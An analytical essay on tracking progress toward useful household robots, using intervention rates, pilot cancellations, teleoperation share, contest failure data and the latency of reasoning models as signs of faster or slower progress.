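How often robots need human help could show within two or three years which forecasts are on track. Suppose a robot needs help three times an hour today, as a package sorter might, and a household would accept one call for help a week. A slow robot might take 35 hours a week to do the chores, so at today's rate it would call for help 105 times a week, and that number would have to halve about 6.7 times. If it halves every six months, the robot would reach one call a week in spring 2030, in time for Levine's forecast. Halving every year would take until the second half of 2033, and halving every two years until about 2040.

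Companies have published only fragments of such a record, like Ultra's figure for a single shift. A company can lower its intervention rate by giving its robots easier work, so the figures are useful only if the jobs stay the same. California publishes how often Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance, and similar figures for robots would be better evidence of progress than videos.

Renewals will take longer to appear in warehouses than in homes. Agility's three-year contracts for its next robots won't come up for renewal until 2030. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that customers can rent 1X's Neo by the month. If 2% of renters cancel each month, 78% will still have the robot after a year, but if 5% do, only 54% will. 1X could publish the share who keep it for a year by the end of 2027, and that would be much more informative than the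 number of people who paid a deposit.

### Signs of slower progress

The same measures can also support an earlier forecast. If useful robots are only five years away, the human help that robots need per hour should already be falling quickly somewhere, and robots should be dropping fewer things.

| Sign | Measure and threshold | View it would hurt | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat intervention rates | Published help per hour falls by less than 30% a year for two years, on the same jobs | A few years | Unknown, for lack of data |
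| Cancelled pilots | Two-thirds of pilots started in 2026 and 2027 end without an order | A few years; if they are in warehouses, also controlled settings first | Isolated cases |
| Continued teleoperation | People control home robots for over 20% of their working time at the end of 2028 | A few years | Present, but expected this early |
| Handling failures that don't fall | Two yearly rounds of the same test show no fewer drops and missed grasps | A few years | One round, one team |
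| Slow reasoning | The best general models still take over five times a person's time in late 2028 | A few years, if it relies on such models | Present |

A fall of 30% a year is about the same as halving every two years, the slowest of the paths above. If nobody publishes intervention rates, that is also a sign of slow progress, since a company with excellent figures would want customers to see them. It is only a mild sign, because a company might instead keep good figures from its competitors.

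One cancelled pilot is weak evidence of slow progress, because companies cancel projects for reasons of cost or strategy, and many would do so even if useful robots were close. Amazon dropped Blue Jay within months, but Ford and General Motors also gave up on driverless taxis while Waymo went on to build a large service. A run of cancellations in warehouses would be much stronger evidence, because conditions there are easier for robots than in homes. But if a warehouse ends a pilot to buy a better robot, that is evidence of progress.

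The amount of teleoperation will become a better measure of progress over time. The Russian magazine Computerra reported in October that Neo was on sale but was controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Mielnik had written in July that it wouldn't be fully autonomous at first. The near and far cases both predict teleoperation in 2026, since Levine expects robots to improve by learning from people's corrections, but they differ on how much will remain by the end of 2028. A slow robot that people still control for 20% of its working time saves little or no human labour.

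A Metaculus question about cheap robots that learn from video, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, lists the continued need for teleoperation in complex tasks as a factor lowering the chance of such a robot. Epoch AI reports that Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for over six months, with people taking over in many unusual cases. How often people take over would be a better guide to the robots' progress than the length of the shifts.

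The best evidence of slow progress in handling objects comes from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), by the winners of the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest. They trained their model for longer and compared its failures on ten tasks with those of the year before. Its success rate rose from 20% to 36%, and failures from doing things in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13.0 to 6.7, but failures of dexterity rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2. (They divided each failure with several causes equally among those causes.)

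This fits the view that robots will learn what to do sooner than they learn to do it well. Dexterity may still be improving, because a robot that no longer fails early reaches more of the difficult steps, where it has more chances to drop or miss objects. Larchenko and colleagues also saw the newer model recover from more of its mistakes. If the number of dropped and missed objects is unchanged after another year of training, it will be harder to attribute those errors to the robot reaching more difficult steps.

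A small change could also disrupt their model. In 2025, it met about three-quarters of the conditions for cooking bacon, but this year it met none. In seven of the ten test scenes, the bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in the training demonstrations. The lower shelf can't be the whole explanation, since the model also failed in the other three scenes. Still, a robot would need to cope with food being moved to be useful in a home.

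A stronger reasoning model can get around some of these failures, but only slowly. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra practise 14 tasks on which their own model was weak, and the average share of each task completed rose from 11% to 64%. A typical attempt took about 17 times as long as the robot's movements alone and cost tens of dollars. Even if the robot moved as fast as a person, Astra would have to work more than three times faster to meet Manifold's time limit. General models have been getting faster and cheaper, so this delay could disappear within a couple of years. If it remains in late 2028, that will be strong evidence against a robot housekeeper by 2030.

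Most simulators pause while the model thinks, which hides this problem. On the 54 tasks that Wang and colleagues ran both ways, Astra completed 23 with pauses and 17 without. The team that tested Astra on real robots also had it cook an egg in a simulated apartment that didn't pause. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for another 90 seconds, and the egg charred.
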